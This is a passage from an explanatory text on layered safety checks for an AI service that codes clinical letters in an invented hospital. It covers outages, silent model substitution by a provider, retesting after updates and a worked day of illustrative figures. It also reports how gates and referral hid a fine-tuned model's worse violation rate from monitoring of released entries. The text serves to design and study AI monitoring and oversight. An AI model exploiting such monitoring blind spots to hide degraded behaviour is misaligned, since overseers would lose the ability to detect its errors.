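In a laboratory test by Wu and colleagues, ClinGuard failed closed to such an extreme that it approved no actions, partly because the test data lacked required forms. This also weakened the test. They planted five kinds of fault in 200 synthetic cases, and four kinds set off the right check in 99% to 100% of cases. The fifth, a missing prerequisite, did so in only 56.5%, because every case already lacked a required document and the check was firing before they planted the fault. Reviewers can't use a check that fires all the time to tell which cases are worse than usual.

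### During an outage

Each component can become unavailable separately, and the right response depends on which one it is.

| What is unavailable | What the invented hospital's service does |
|---|---|
| The model | Queues letters; staff read the urgent ones |
| The patient record | Holds all entries, because the identity and allergy checks can't run |
| The drug database | Releases diagnoses that pass, holds drug entries |
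| The confidence score | Releases nothing automatically; refers urgent letters and holds the rest |
| The decision log | Starts no new model calls |
| Reviewers | Holds referred letters and keeps the threshold where it is |

ClinGuard's design sends the remaining work to people when its monitoring detects trouble. This is safe only if enough people are available. If 200 letters arrive every hour, a three-hour outage leaves 600, which would take staff 20 hours to read. The hospital has to sort them without the model, for example by sender and by words such as "urgent" or "stop taking". If 30 of the 600 are urgent, staff can read those in an hour and leave the rest for the service when it is running again.

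When the service returns, it should compare each queued letter with the patient's current record, because a nurse may have added an allergy while the letter was waiting.

An outage is more awkward when nobody notices it because the provider has substituted another model. In Yang's study, the provider used a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches for one grader. In 36 of these, the only sign was the version name returned with each reply. The hospital's software should compare that name with the tested version and hold the entry if they differ.

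### What to retest after an update

Because the defences depend on one another, changing one usually means retesting others.

| Change | What to retest or reset |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Confidence calibration, referral rate, error rates by language and clinic, baselines for monitoring |
| Code or drug list | Invalid-code rate, share of probability that masking removes, confidence for new codes |
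| Anomaly threshold | Confidence calibration, number of letters that reach reviewers |
| Referral threshold | Reviewers' workload and catch rate, sampling weights for audits |

Wu and colleagues require teams to test changes to rules and thresholds on stored cases, checking both which cases the new version would newly allow and which it would newly block. A team that has just fixed a dangerous gap tends to check only the newly allowed cases, or only whether the gap has closed.

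Such a test takes little work when only a rule has changed, because the software can apply the new rule to facts it has already extracted. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), on safety rules for mental-health chatbots, reports that one revised rule changed the result for 5 of 294 stored conversations, all from passed to blocked. Someone can read five conversations in a few minutes and decide whether the change is right.

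A new model takes longer because it has to read the letters again. The invented hospital could run it in shadow mode on a week's 14,000 letters. If its entries differ from the old model's for 3% of them, coders have 420 letters to read, which takes 14 hours. The entries for the other 13,580 may also contain errors, but the service was already making those errors.

Checks can hide that a model has become worse. When the Duke researchers trained Llama 8B further on safety examples, the training damaged its ability to fill in the safety card, and its violation rate without the gates rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three test sets. With the gates and referral in place, the rate of violations reaching users stayed close to zero. A hospital that monitored only released entries would have seen nothing wrong, while its reviewers received many more letters. Adding 400 examples of correctly formatted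 cards to the training data fixed the problem.

### One day in the invented hospital

The following example combines all the defences, using illustrative figures. Of the day's 2,000 letters, 40 don't belong because they concern another patient or are incomplete. Another 5 belong but contain a false statement. The model misreads 5% of the sound letters that reach it. A letter is "faulty" if it would put a wrong entry in a patient's record.

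| Step | Letters stopped or referred | Of these, faulty | Letters left | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | | | 2,000 | 45 |
| Format, language and identity rules | 50 stopped | 30 | 1,950 | 15 |
| Anomaly score | 20 stopped | 1 | 1,930 | 14 |
| Model reads and codes | | | 1,930 | 110 |
| Hard checks on codes, drugs and allergies | 45 referred | 35 | 1,885 | 75 |
| High-risk drugs | 55 referred | 5 | 1,830 | 70 |
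| Confidence below 0.975 | 200 referred | 45 | 1,630 | 25 |

The service stops 70 letters, refers 300 and releases 1,630, 25 of which are wrong. The cardiologist's letter is among the 55 with high-risk drugs, and the urgent care clinic's letter is among the 45 that fail a hard check. A letter like the one that led to the wrong amlodipine entry passes every step.

The 25 wrongly released letters are not a random selection of the faulty ones:

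| Fault | Letters that reached the model | Referred | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter doesn't belong | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| False statement in the letter | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Model error | 96 | 82 | 14 |

The later checks catch 85% of the model's errors but only 3 of the 14 letters that were faulty before the model read them. The model can copy a faulty letter perfectly, with high confidence and valid codes, so doubling the number of output checks would do little about the other 11. Comparing the age and sex in each letter with the patient's record could catch several of them.

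Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors in referred letters correct 68 and miss 17, so 42 wrong entries reach the record. The total is sensitive to the interactions between the defences:

| Change | Wrongly released | Missed by reviewers | Wrong entries in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Software computes confidence after masking, which lifts 20 wrong entries above the threshold | 45 | 13 | 58 |
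| Reviewers catch only a third of errors | 25 | 57 | 82 |

Staff spend about 12 hours a day on the 370 stopped and referred letters. Auditing 5% of the released letters takes almost three more hours and finds about one of the 25 errors a day.
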